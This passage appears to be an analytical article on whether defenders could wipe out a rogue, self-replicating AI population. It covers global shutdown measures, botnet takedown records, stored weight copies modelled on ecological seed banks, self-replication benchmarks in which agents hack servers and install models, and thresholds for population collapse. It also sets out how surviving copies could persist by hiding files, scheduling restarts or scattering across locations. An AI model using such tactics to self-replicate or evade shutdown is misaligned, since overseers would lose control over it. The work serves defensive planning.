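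The most drastic measure is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so equipment in many data centres might survive while the power grid outside failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

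Shutting down the internet would do enormous economic harm and disrupt public safety, industrial control systems and the armed forces. It would also be hard to do completely. The American government's best chance might be the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI that already had the addresses wouldn't need the system. Physically cutting major connections could disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellite links would remain.

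Vermeer stresses that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it. A copy on a working server can run without a connection, so a shutdown might barely reduce the number of running copies. The main exception would be copies that use stolen access keys to reach a model on a company's servers, which would stop working once they lost the connection. The shutdown would also make it harder for defenders to coordinate their next steps.

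The third measure is to release specialised AI programs that either compete with the rogue copies for computing power or find and delete them. This would damage society less than the other two measures, and the programs could in principle reach any machine they could break into. But nobody has built such programs for this purpose, and one powerful enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

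Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. The assessment deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better when defenders know where their targets are. For a population like the invented one, on 200 large servers, finding the targets might therefore matter more than having a weapon with global reach.

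### What came back after botnet takedowns

The closest thing to measured results comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually through command servers. Companies and police have carried out large strikes against botnets, and security researchers have tracked what happened afterwards.

TrickBot, which criminals used to steal from bank accounts and spread ransomware, shows how a percentage can mislead. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reported that TrickBot used more than a million infected computers when Microsoft announced legal action against it on 12 October 2020. By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had eliminated 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). This included 62 of the 69 original servers and 58 of the 59 replacements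 the operators had tried to add, according to SecurityWeek.

The 94% refers to servers, not infected computers. At first the takedown isolated only a small share of the infected computers. Later, the remaining command servers that researchers observed could no longer respond to them, which made the strike more effective, but the computers could still be infected.

TrickBot took at most about seven months after the takedown to regain a leading position, ranking first among malware families in May, June and September 2021. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown. That count isn't directly comparable with the earlier million, and it doesn't show how many machines the criminals controlled at one time.

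The strike on Emotet, another botnet, was more thorough. Police took its servers offline in late January 2021. NetSec.news reports that an estimated 1.6 million devices were infected at the time, and that a clean-up led by German law enforcement removed the malware from infected devices on 25 April. Emotet reappeared on 14 November, after almost ten months. *Emotet Redux*, by the telecoms company Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries since that return. The Hacker News (2022) reported the figure in March, about four months after Emotet reappeared.

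That is roughly 8% of the earlier total, although the two figures cover different lengths of time and neither is a count of machines active on a given day. Before the summer of 2019, Black Lotus Labs had seen an average of only 40,000 active machines a day, so the revived Emotet may have been closer to its former working size than the 8% suggests. Emotet also had some initial help from TrickBot, a botnet that had survived the loss of 94% of its servers, in coming back after police had almost entirely removed it.

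Later operations had similarly mixed results. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over the servers of Qakbot, which had infected about 700,000 computers, and used them to send out a program that uninstalled it. Qakbot reappeared in a small email campaign less than four months later. In May 2025 investigators disabled about 2,300 web domains used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that had infected about 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. By July Lumma's activity had returned to roughly its usual level.

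Also in May 2025, police in several countries took down about 300 servers and 650 domains in a phase of Operation Endgame, a long-running campaign against malware. Their targets included Qakbot and TrickBot, years after earlier operations against both. These counts don't give the share of infected machines removed. The operation also covered several malware groups at once, so it has no single recovery time to compare with the others.

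Duo points out that botnet takedowns often have only a temporary effect because the criminals remain free to obtain new servers. The infected computers don't rebuild the botnet themselves, but a capable running copy of a rogue AI might rebuild its population, because it could do the work of both the infected machine and the criminal who controls it. That makes a few surviving copies more dangerous than a few leftover bots. But a strike that stopped every running copy would remove the operators too, and the population could return only if a person or an automatic process restarted a stored copy.

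Most of the 1.6 million devices in the Emotet botnet could not have run a model like Kimi K3, although they could have stored files or helped to steal access to better machines. The size of past botnets is therefore poor evidence for how many copies of a large model could run, but it is more relevant to small models that fit on ordinary computers.

### Stopping programs or taking away hardware

In the invented case, the first strike cuts the number of running copies from 10,000 to 100. Each server runs 50 copies, so the remaining copies are on two of the original 200 servers. If the strike had missed one more server, another 50 copies would still be running.

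Suppose defenders stop the programs on the other 198 servers but leave the machines switched on and the accounts open. The number of running copies would fall to 100, but perhaps only briefly. Kimi K3 was ready to answer requests 11 minutes after Hyperstack started it on its H100s. If the surviving copies had the passwords and the files were still in place, they might restart the programs on the other servers and return to 10,000 copies within an hour. A second strike the next day would then face the original population.

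If defenders instead seize the machines, or close the accounts and replace every stolen password, the survivors have only two servers. They could start more copies on them, but the copies would share the same chips, and beyond a certain point each would work more slowly. The number of copies could therefore recover before the population's ability to do work did. To regain its former capacity, the population would have to steal or rent 198 more servers, which would cost about $10.8 million a month to rent.

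Suppose each server earned enough every month to pay for itself and rent one more. The number of servers would double monthly, growing from two to 200 in six to seven months. Theft could make this much faster, and a chip shortage could make it slower. Defenders would still have a period when the population was small, which they might not get by stopping programs alone.

Closing accounts is also less destructive than disabling hardware, since the owner can keep using the machine. But it works only if defenders find every way back in, including accounts the copies haven't yet used. Defenders would count the same 100 copies just after the strike whether or not any such accounts remained, so the count alone is not a good measure of success.

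### Why the survivors are not a random sample

A strike spares the copies it can't reach. The seven original TrickBot servers left after Microsoft's first wave were "internet of things" devices, a category that includes routers and cameras, according to HotHardware's *Dastardly Trickbot Botnet Has Nearly Been Defeated By Microsoft*. The ordinary rented servers, which a hosting company can switch off under a court order, were gone. Of the measures Vermeer considered, an electromagnetic pulse would likewise tend to spare machines in well-shielded buildings, and cutting off an access key would spare copies that had their own weights.

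Suppose that 190 of the 200 servers in the invented case are rented and the other ten are hacked machines whose owners suspect nothing. Defenders shut down all 190 rented servers, with the help of the companies that own them, but find only eight of the ten hacked ones. This stops 99% of the copies, but the two servers still running are both hacked, so hacked servers have gone from 5% of the population to all of it.

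The first strike stopped only 80% of the hacked servers. If the defenders repeated it with the same success rate, and the outcomes were independent, they would have a 64% chance of stopping both remaining servers. They would expect a 98% chance if they still assumed that the strike was 99% likely to stop each server. Even 64% is probably too optimistic, because the two servers escaped a search that found the other eight and may be better hidden.

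Repeating the strike could still work against copies that survived only because, say, a hosting company was slow to act on a request. But defenders may not know whether the remaining copies are vulnerable to the same strike until they try again, and a failed attempt gives those copies more time to spread or hide.

Defenders may not know how many copies survived, either. Microsoft's 94% was a share of the 128 servers it had identified, so any server it hadn't found would be missing from both the total and the number left. In the invented case, defenders might correctly report that they had stopped 9,900 of the 10,000 copies they knew about. If another ten servers, running 500 copies between them, had never appeared on their list, there would be 600 survivors rather than 100.

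## Restarting from stored copies

A copy stored on an unplugged disk can stay there for years without doing anything that defenders could detect. It uses no electricity, whereas a running server that defenders have missed does, and the server's owner may eventually notice the bill. Ecologists have studied a similar problem in living things for more than half a century. In many populations, a large share of the members are dormant, so counting only the active ones underestimates the population.

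### Seed banks in nature

Dormancy is a reversible state of low activity that protects an organism from harsh conditions. The dormant members of a population form its seed bank, a term that comes from plants, whose seeds can survive in the soil for years. *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* (Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to everything from viruses to mammals, and reports that 90% or more of the bacteria and fungi in soil can be dormant. A drought that killed every active microbe in such soil would kill at most a tenth of the population.

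A seed bank can also be more varied than the active population. In one alpine grassland, the species growing above ground and those in the soil as seeds overlapped by only 20%. Seeds also slow the loss of genetic diversity within a single species. Small populations lose variants by chance. Biologists express the speed of this loss as an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose variants equally fast. If individuals spend an average of β generations in the seed bank, the effective size is β² times larger. So 100 plants whose seeds wait five generations on average lose diversity about as slowly as 2,500 plants without a seed bank. When only 50 heath hens were left, there were no dormant birds to restore the variety the population had lost.

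Ecologists use the term "storage effect" more narrowly, for the way dormancy can let competing species live together. Some desert plants do best in wet early winters and others in drier early summers. Each grows when conditions favour it and survives the rest of the time as seeds, so neither group drives the other out. Stored copies of several AI models could similarly preserve one that was doing badly when a strike arrived. A thousand copies of the same file would be harder to delete than one, but would add no diversity.

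Some seeds stay dormant even when conditions are ideal, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. The plant loses some growth in good years, but a late frost can't kill all its offspring at once. Partly for this reason, a bank of dormant seeds makes a population less likely to die out through bad luck when conditions vary, as Nevermann, Gros and Lennon (2025) note in *A Game of Life with dormancy*.

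Persistent infections are closer to the problem defenders would face, because doctors are also trying to eliminate something that can hide. Antiviral drugs can push HIV in the blood below the level that standard tests detect, but the virus usually returns within weeks if the patient stops taking them, because some infected immune cells carry it in a dormant form that the drugs don't affect. Similarly, a small fraction of bacteria, called persister cells, survive antibiotics because random differences in gene activity have made them dormant. Lennon and colleagues stress that these cells have not acquired a resistance mutation.

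Restarting from stored copies differs from evolutionary rescue, in which the survivors of a first strike are the members that could withstand it. Persister cells survive because they are inactive, and their descendants can be as vulnerable as the cells that died. Likewise, an AI population restarted from stored copies would be the same as the old one, so repeating the first strike might work as well as it did before, unless someone had changed the copies in the meantime. Defenders would therefore have to keep striking, but they wouldn't necessarily need a new kind of strike.

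### Model files as seeds

*Dormancy in the origin, evolution and persistence of life on Earth* (Webster and Lennon, 2025) defines dormancy broadly enough to include things that aren't alive. Something can be dormant if it has more and less active states, can move between them, and is better protected from decay in the less active one. An AI model clearly has two such states, and a file on a disk is safer than a running copy, which can lose its hardware or run out of money. It is doubtful whether a model meets the condition of moving between states, because something outside the file has to load it onto a computer, whereas a seed contains what it needs to respond to water and warmth.

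One of their simulations covers a comparable case. A molecule can copy itself only while it is active, and a second molecule, a catalyst, activates it. With more catalyst, a larger share of the self-copying molecules was active. These molecules were also less likely to disappear altogether if they were protected from decay while inactive. For a stored model, the catalyst would be whatever starts it.

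A model loses much less by storing a copy of itself than a bacterium loses by going dormant. *Bacillus* bacteria take about eight hours to form a spore, according to Lennon and colleagues, and in ideal conditions a cell could have produced ten million descendants in that time. A running model loses almost nothing by saving a copy, because it keeps running. A hard drive large enough for Kimi K3 costs at most a few hundred dollars, a tiny fraction of a month's rent for the chips needed to run it. Stored at the same precision, a model with 27 billion weights would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy and the smaller model about two minutes.

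Biological seed banks run down as seeds age, get buried or are eaten. Fewer than 10% of the seeds of one annual plant in the Sonoran Desert lasted beyond five years, although tiny lake animals have hatched from sediment more than a century old. Disks fail too, but copying a file to a new disk before the old one fails preserves it exactly.

### A model with running and stored copies

Ecologists often divide a population with a seed bank into two compartments, active and dormant. Active individuals reproduce and die, dormant ones don't reproduce and usually die more slowly, and individuals move between the two. The same structure works for AI with a small adjustment. Starting a copy from a file doesn't remove the file from storage, as sprouting removes a seed from the seed bank, and saving a file doesn't stop the copy that saved it.

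If R is the number of running copies and S the number of stored copies, then:

daily change in R = (b − d) × R + g × S

daily change in S = c × R − m × S

Each running copy starts others at rate b, shuts down at rate d, and creates stored copies at rate c. Each stored copy is restarted at rate g and disappears at rate m.

A strike on running copies lowers R or raises d, but it does not change g × S. Suppose defenders stop all 10,000 running copies in the invented case but 20 stored copies remain, each leading to a restart once every 100 days on average. The first restart would come after five days on average, and the chance of no restart in the first 30 days would be only about 0.25%.

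Keeping up the strike would help, but it wouldn't cause extinction while restarts continued. If each restarted copy ran for half a day before defenders stopped it, and started no others, an average of 0.1 copies would be running at any moment. Defenders who checked at a random time would find nothing running about 90% of the time, even though the population could still recover if they relaxed.

The population eventually dies out only if each stored copy leads on average to fewer than one new stored copy. In symbols, this requires d > b and g × c < m × (d − b). If stored copies never disappear, m is zero and no strike on running copies can meet this condition.

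Suppose instead that stored copies last a year on average, so that each leads to 3.65 restarts. If one restarted copy in ten saved a new file before defenders stopped it, each stored copy would lead to about 0.37 new ones, and the supply would gradually shrink. If one in three did, the figure would be about 1.2, and the supply would grow even though almost no copies were running at any given time.

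Even if no restarted copy ever saved a file, the last of the 20 stored copies would survive for about 3.6 years on average, and defenders would have to deal with about 73 restarts in that time. Few emergency operations could continue that long, especially if they disrupted ordinary computer use.

The July 2026 OpenAI case is a small example of regrowth from an intact source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a message board used by the company's agents reappeared after a wipe. OpenAI was still running the models, so this was not self-replication.

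### Finding every stored copy

Defenders could instead try to reduce S to zero. Suppose that the 20 stored copies are in unrelated places and that defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one. They would find 18 on average, but their chance of finding all 20 would be 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each one.

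A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the chance of finding every file from 12% to 82%. But the second search probably wouldn't be as good, because the files the first one missed are likely to be better hidden.

The result changes a great deal if the files are stored together. If all 20 are in one account that defenders have a 90% chance of finding, they have a 90% chance of finding every file and a 10% chance of finding none. They still find 18 on average. With five files in each of four accounts, the chance of finding all of them is 66%. The chance of finding every file therefore depends more on how many separate places defenders have to search than on how many files there are.

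Storing copies with the same provider can have a similar effect. A storage company that finds one copy might be able to search all its customers' accounts for identical files, if it can read them. That would be much easier than 20 separate investigations. But the company has to cooperate, and its own backups might preserve files it has removed from customers' accounts.

A single separate copy can undo much of this advantage. Suppose 20 files are in the shared account and one more is on a disk in somebody's house, and defenders have an even chance of finding the disk. Their chance of finding every copy drops from 90% to 45%, although more than 95% of the files are still in one place.

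Defenders would also have to decide when to stop looking. Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two search teams could estimate the number of files in a similar way. If one team found 15 files and the other found 12, with nine in common, the second team would have found 60% of the first team's files. If it also found 60% of all files, there would be 20 in total. Together the teams would have found 18, so two would probably be missing. The estimate is too low when some files are much harder to find than others, and both teams might miss an unplugged disk.

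### What it takes to start a file

All these calculations assume that something will start the files. If nothing ever does, a million files are less dangerous than a single running copy, because g in the two-compartment model is zero and the size of S makes no difference.

To restart, a stored model needs suitable hardware, software that can load it, and something to give the command. A person could give it, as could a copy that is still running or a scheduled job, which is a program set to run automatically at a particular time. A scheduled job has to be on a machine that is switched on and has access to hardware that can run the model. Defenders can look for such machines, and some jobs will fail on their own as passwords change or accounts close for lack of payment.

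This is a strong reply to the seed-bank comparison, but it is stronger once no copies are running. If 100 copies are still running after a first strike, each could start any file it can reach, if it can also find hardware. Once a second strike has stopped all 100, only people and scheduled jobs can start the files. Suppose that 20 files remain, only two are linked to scheduled jobs, and nobody wants to start the others. If defenders have a 90% chance of disabling each job, they have an 81% chance of disabling both. With the same 90% chance of finding each file, they would have a 12% chance of finding all 20.

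Defenders might therefore do better to search for whatever could start the stored copies than for the copies themselves. A second strike soon after the first would also give the survivors less time to set up new jobs or save copies where someone else might use them.

A job scheduled for a certain date might restart the model while defenders were still watching, but a person with a copy on disk could wait until the operation was over. Defenders could keep watching until any jobs they missed had run, though it would be harder to outlast a patient person.

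A file containing only the weights would restore a model's general abilities but not the memory or instructions in its scaffold, including anything its predecessors had learned about finding and setting up computers. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, passing debugging notes from one generation of copies to the next raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. A copy saved with its notes might therefore restart a population much more easily than the weights alone.

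### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well running models can set up further copies. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new hardware and keeping them running there. The five leading models in the study posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. On 15 of the 20 groups, one of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, according to a later summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

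The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its own summary of RepliBench that models were good at obtaining computing power but had trouble setting up copies and keeping access to the hardware. AISI also cautioned that a model that passed every separate task might still fail at the whole sequence.

By May 2026 researchers had tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent received a single instruction to break into a server and install a working model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Excluding refusals, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33%. A larger but slightly older Qwen model succeeded in 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

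The researchers made the servers easy targets, each with a single weakness and no further defences, so success rates against real servers would probably be lower. The Claude and GPT models also couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. That makes the result weaker evidence that these models can copy themselves, but it shows that a population could also return if a surviving copy of one model restarted a stored copy of a different one. A population that depended on a company's servers could leave open-weight successors behind before losing access.

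In another demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to a Qwen model on a rented machine. It installed itself on a second machine, that copy installed itself on a third, and the third copy installed itself on a fourth. The four machines were on three continents, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. But the researchers had chosen machines with suitable chips and told each copy where to find the next machine, so the test gives little indication of how long a copy would need to find hardware for itself.

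Anthropic ran tests on cheaper hardware in October 2026. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) had a model with 9 billion weights try to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a much more capable open-weight model, tried to spread a model with 8 billion weights across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

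Critics objected that this wasn't really self-replication, because GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices and ran on a separate server while it copied the smaller model onto them. The devices also had an entry point that required no login, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The Anthropic researchers called the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

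The separate server matters for a second strike. If defenders had shut it down, the eight small models would have kept running, but nothing in the test showed that they could have spread further. The population would have been large by the number of running models but unable to grow. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. Their rough estimate is that small models will match GLM-5.2 at these tasks by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

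They also expect a population on cheap devices to grow slowly, doubling over days. If each doubling took three days, the 100 survivors in the invented case would grow back to 10,000 in about 20 days, and a single restarted copy would take about 40. Under these assumptions, if a second strike stopped all 100 survivors but someone immediately started one remaining file, full recovery would be delayed by only about three weeks.

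All these tests began with a model that researchers had already started and instructed. The results help estimate b, the rate at which running copies could start others if they tried. They provide almost no evidence about g after the last running copy has stopped, because g then depends on whether a person or a scheduled job restarts a file.

### Private weights and open weights

Defenders are most likely to succeed in removing every rogue stored copy when the weights are private. The developers of models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights on their own systems, so a rogue population would depend on files that a thief or the model itself had taken. There might be only a few of these files, and the developer would have the records and the incentive to trace them. The developer would still have its original files, but a copy started from them under proper supervision wouldn't be rogue.

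Defenders don't have that chance with open-weight models, because nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded the files. Removing a model from Hugging Face would eliminate the most convenient source but leave the copies people have already downloaded.

Rogue copies might use such sites as well. In some runs of the May 2026 experiments, the agent worked out that the model's weights were on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Nobody had suggested this. A surviving copy of an open-weight model therefore doesn't need to have saved any files before a strike, because other people have already done so.

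Governments would find it hard to ban these files because so many people use them legitimately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. By late 2025, open models processed about a third of the text on the service. Most people who run an open-weight model use it for ordinary work, and those copies are not part of a rogue population.

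Defenders would need to know what made the original population rogue before they could estimate how dangerous the remaining model files were. If the cause was in the scaffold, such as an instruction to keep spreading, a freshly downloaded model would lack it until someone added it again. If training had put the tendency into the weights, every download would have it, and someone could restart the population without meaning to.

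New rogue copies could keep appearing even if each stored file is very unlikely to be used to start one. Suppose that 100,000 people have the weights and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of starting a rogue copy, deliberately or by accident. A new one would start every ten days on average. If defenders caught nine in ten before they spread, a rogue population would still begin to grow about once every 100 days. Two well-timed strikes could clear the running copies, but defenders would then need a permanent system for catching new ones.

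## Whether a small group of survivors would keep shrinking

The calculations so far mostly assume that running copies multiply when defenders leave them alone. Small populations of animals and plants sometimes keep shrinking instead, even after whatever reduced them has stopped. If small groups of AI copies did the same, a second strike wouldn't have to reach every survivor, because the few it missed would die out on their own.

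A small population can die out through bad luck or through an Allee effect, a disadvantage of having few members that made some of the simulated tumours easier to eliminate. Luck helps defenders only against very small remnants, but an Allee effect could make a group of hundreds or even thousands shrink.

### Dying out by chance

Suppose, as before, that each running copy starts others at rate b and shuts down at rate d, with b greater than d. The population grows on average, but any copy may shut down before starting another. *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* (Tavaré, 2025) gives the probability that one copy's descendants eventually die out as d/b. If there are n copies at the start and their lines of descent are independent, all of them die out with probability (d/b)^n. If d were at least as large as b, extinction would be certain.

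Let b be 1.1 and d be 1, so that 11 copies start for every ten that shut down. A population that starts from one copy then has a 91% chance of dying out. The chance is 39% for ten copies, under 1% for 50, and about one in 14,000 for the 100 survivors in the invented case. If b were twice d, the chance for ten copies would be about one in 1,000.

The formula understates the chance of extinction if the copies share hardware. Fifty copies on one server all stop when the server does, so 100 copies on two servers may behave more like a population of two than one of 100. If the same rates applied to servers, the chance of extinction would be 83%.

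A minimum viable population depends on how much extinction risk conservation biologists will accept, and over what period. With b at 1.1 and d at 1, a 95% chance of lasting indefinitely requires 32 independent copies, and a 99% chance requires 49. Each extra copy makes extinction a little less likely, and there is no threshold at either number.

Real populations also face bad conditions that affect every member at once. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) explain in *Stochastic models of population extinction* that in a stable environment, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of members the environment can support, so large populations practically never die out by chance. Under strongly varying conditions, this time may grow much more slowly, so that doubling the population only doubles its expected lifetime. If bad conditions last long enough, extra numbers hardly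 help. For AI copies, a bad period might be a months-long crackdown by hosting companies.

### The Allee effect in nature

*Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect* (Méndez, Assaf and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a weak Allee effect, in which small populations grow slowly, from a strong one, in which populations below a threshold called the critical population size shrink. Some researchers count random births and deaths as a cause of the Allee effect, but others object that bad luck doesn't make any individual less fit.

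The Allee effect is named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and Edith Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) found evidence in the wild. In records of the moth's spread across the United States from 1996 to 2008, colonies were less likely to persist if they occupied too small an area.

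Pest controllers would like to exploit the Allee effect. According to *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, a species pushed below its Allee threshold could go extinct "without further intervention". Without such a threshold, pest controllers have to kill or remove every animal that might breed. Defenders face the same problem if AI copies have no Allee effect.

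Many of the biological reasons small populations keep shrinking don't apply to AI. *Mazes to Study the Effects of Spatial Complexity, Predation and Population Density* cites a meta-analysis of natural populations in which difficulty finding a mate was among the most common causes, but AI copies don't need mates. Weaker group defence and less cooperative feeding were also common causes, and similar problems could plausibly affect AI copies that help one another avoid detection or break into computers.

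A small population may not shrink even if being small puts it at a disadvantage. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* distinguishes a component Allee effect, which harms one part of life such as breeding, from a demographic one, which lowers overall growth. A small group can have the first without the second if other benefits of being small make up for the harm. For example, a few AI copies might be worse at hacking but face less competition for chips and attract less attention.

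### A critical population size for AI copies

Crawley and Tanaka show how an Allee effect could arise among AI agents. Their model divides time into intervals, each lasting as long as an average attempt to add copies. In each interval, a fraction μ of the running copies drops out.

Suppose that every copy works alone. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ copies on average. A population of N copies therefore gains κqN and loses μN:

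change in N per interval = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Its size makes no difference to the percentage rate.

Now suppose that all N copies collaborate on one attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). Crawley and Tanaka assume that a success adds κN copies, as it might if the group found a way into a large computer system and every member could then start copies there. The equation becomes:

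change in N per interval = N × (κp(N) − μ)

The break-even probability, p_crit, is still μ/κ. But if p(N) rises with N, a large population can be above break-even while a small one is below it.

To find a formula for p(N), the model treats an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching slightly deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed, but each extra level multiplies the work. If the useful work a group does is proportional to its size, every doubling of the group removes the same fraction of the remaining failures:

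p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success probability of a reference group of N_ref copies, such as one a developer has tested. The collaboration gain, β, measures how much extra copies help. When β is 0.035, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%.

Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

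In the paper's example, a developer has tested groups of up to 16 copies. A group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even success rate is 20%, and β is 0.035. The critical size is therefore 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 copies. A group of 16 would shrink, but a deployment of 500 would grow.

With these values, the original 10,000 copies in the invented case would succeed 28% of the time and grow. The 100 survivors would succeed less than 16% of the time and shrink even without a second strike, but slowly. If a success doubles the population before losses and a fifth of the copies drop out in each interval, the group would take about 13 intervals to halve and 27 to fall to 16. If an attempt took a day, defenders would have to wait almost four weeks for the group to fall to 16, and someone could restart stored copies in the meantime.

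The same 100 survivors would regrow if they were modestly more capable. If 16 copies succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size falls to 16 × (0.85/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 90. Crawley and Tanaka don't make this calculation, but it follows from their formula. The survivors would be only just above the critical size, so they would need about 75 intervals to double.

The answer changes so much because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, about 29 here, which turns small differences in success rates into large differences in the critical size. A rise from 10% to 15% is small compared with the recent jump between Claude models reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

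### Why the threshold is blurred

These equations describe averages. Brian Dennis, of the University of Idaho, showed that once a model includes chance, the critical size is the point where the probability of survival changes fastest. A population slightly below it can still recover by luck, and one slightly above it can still die out.

All-or-nothing attempts make the average especially misleading. In the example with 20% losses, a successful interval multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failed one multiplies it by 0.8. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1. But a typical run of five intervals has one success and four failures, which multiply the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74. A typical population therefore loses about a quarter of its members in five intervals, while a few lucky ones grow enough to keep the average steady.

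*Pushed beyond the brink* (Roth and Schreiber, 2014) gives the general condition for persistence in a randomly varying environment. It depends on the geometric mean of growth, which multiplies the results of successive periods instead of adding them. By that measure, break-even in the example is about 27.5% rather than 20%. The critical size rises from 463 to about 7,800, or from 90 to about 1,500 for the more capable copies, so the 100 survivors would usually shrink in both cases.

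That is encouraging for defenders, but it depends on the survivors relying on one shared attempt at a time. If a success added only 10% to the population and losses were 2% per interval, the first threshold would be about 615 rather than 7,800. Copies could also split into teams and make several attempts at once, which would make their growth steadier.

### Whether more copies really do better

Nobody has measured β, μ, κ or p_ref for a real rogue population. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. The best evidence on β comes from agents doing other things.

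In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents try to recreate large computer programs from scratch in six hours, without a central manager. Adding agents improved the results, but with diminishing returns. On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, the programs passed an average of 19% of the tests with one agent, 21% with eight, 27% with 32 and 29% with 128. On one of the tasks, the pass rate rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

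Treating those pass rates as success probabilities gives a β of about 0.026 for the five tasks and 0.056 for the single task. With the other values in the 463-copy example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,500 for the lower β and 130 for the higher one. But writing software is only part of what a rogue population would have to do, and a group that passes more tests may not succeed at joint attempts more often.

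Crawley and Tanaka also fit their formula to OpenAI's published results for one, four and 16 agents. On a test of exploiting known software weaknesses, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. The critical size would then be between 88 and about 1,780, so the 100 survivors could be above or below it. On a test of finding obscure information online, where extra agents helped much more, β ranged from 0.113 to 0.328, and the critical size would be between 23 and 45. Each fit used just three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger groups.

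Other experiments suggest that collaboration can be useless or harmful. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on a financial task that was easy to divide, and up to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order. Adding agents generally made results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats this cut-off as a practical rule rather than a universal law.

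In those experiments, a team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each agent had less as the team grew. A rogue population that gained copies would usually gain computing power as well. The results are therefore better evidence about how to divide a fixed set of chips than about whether 10,000 copies with 200 servers would outperform 100 copies with two servers.

Agents may also be bad at cooperating. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) found that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini, and several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. These findings might not apply to newer systems,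 such as the agents that shared discoveries in the July 2026 OpenAI incident.

Crawley and Tanaka also tried other assumptions about how much useful work a larger group does. If doubling the number of copies raised useful work by only about 65%, the critical size in their example would rise from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck gradually stopped extra copies from helping, the critical size would be about 550, but with a slightly lower β, no population could grow, whatever its size.

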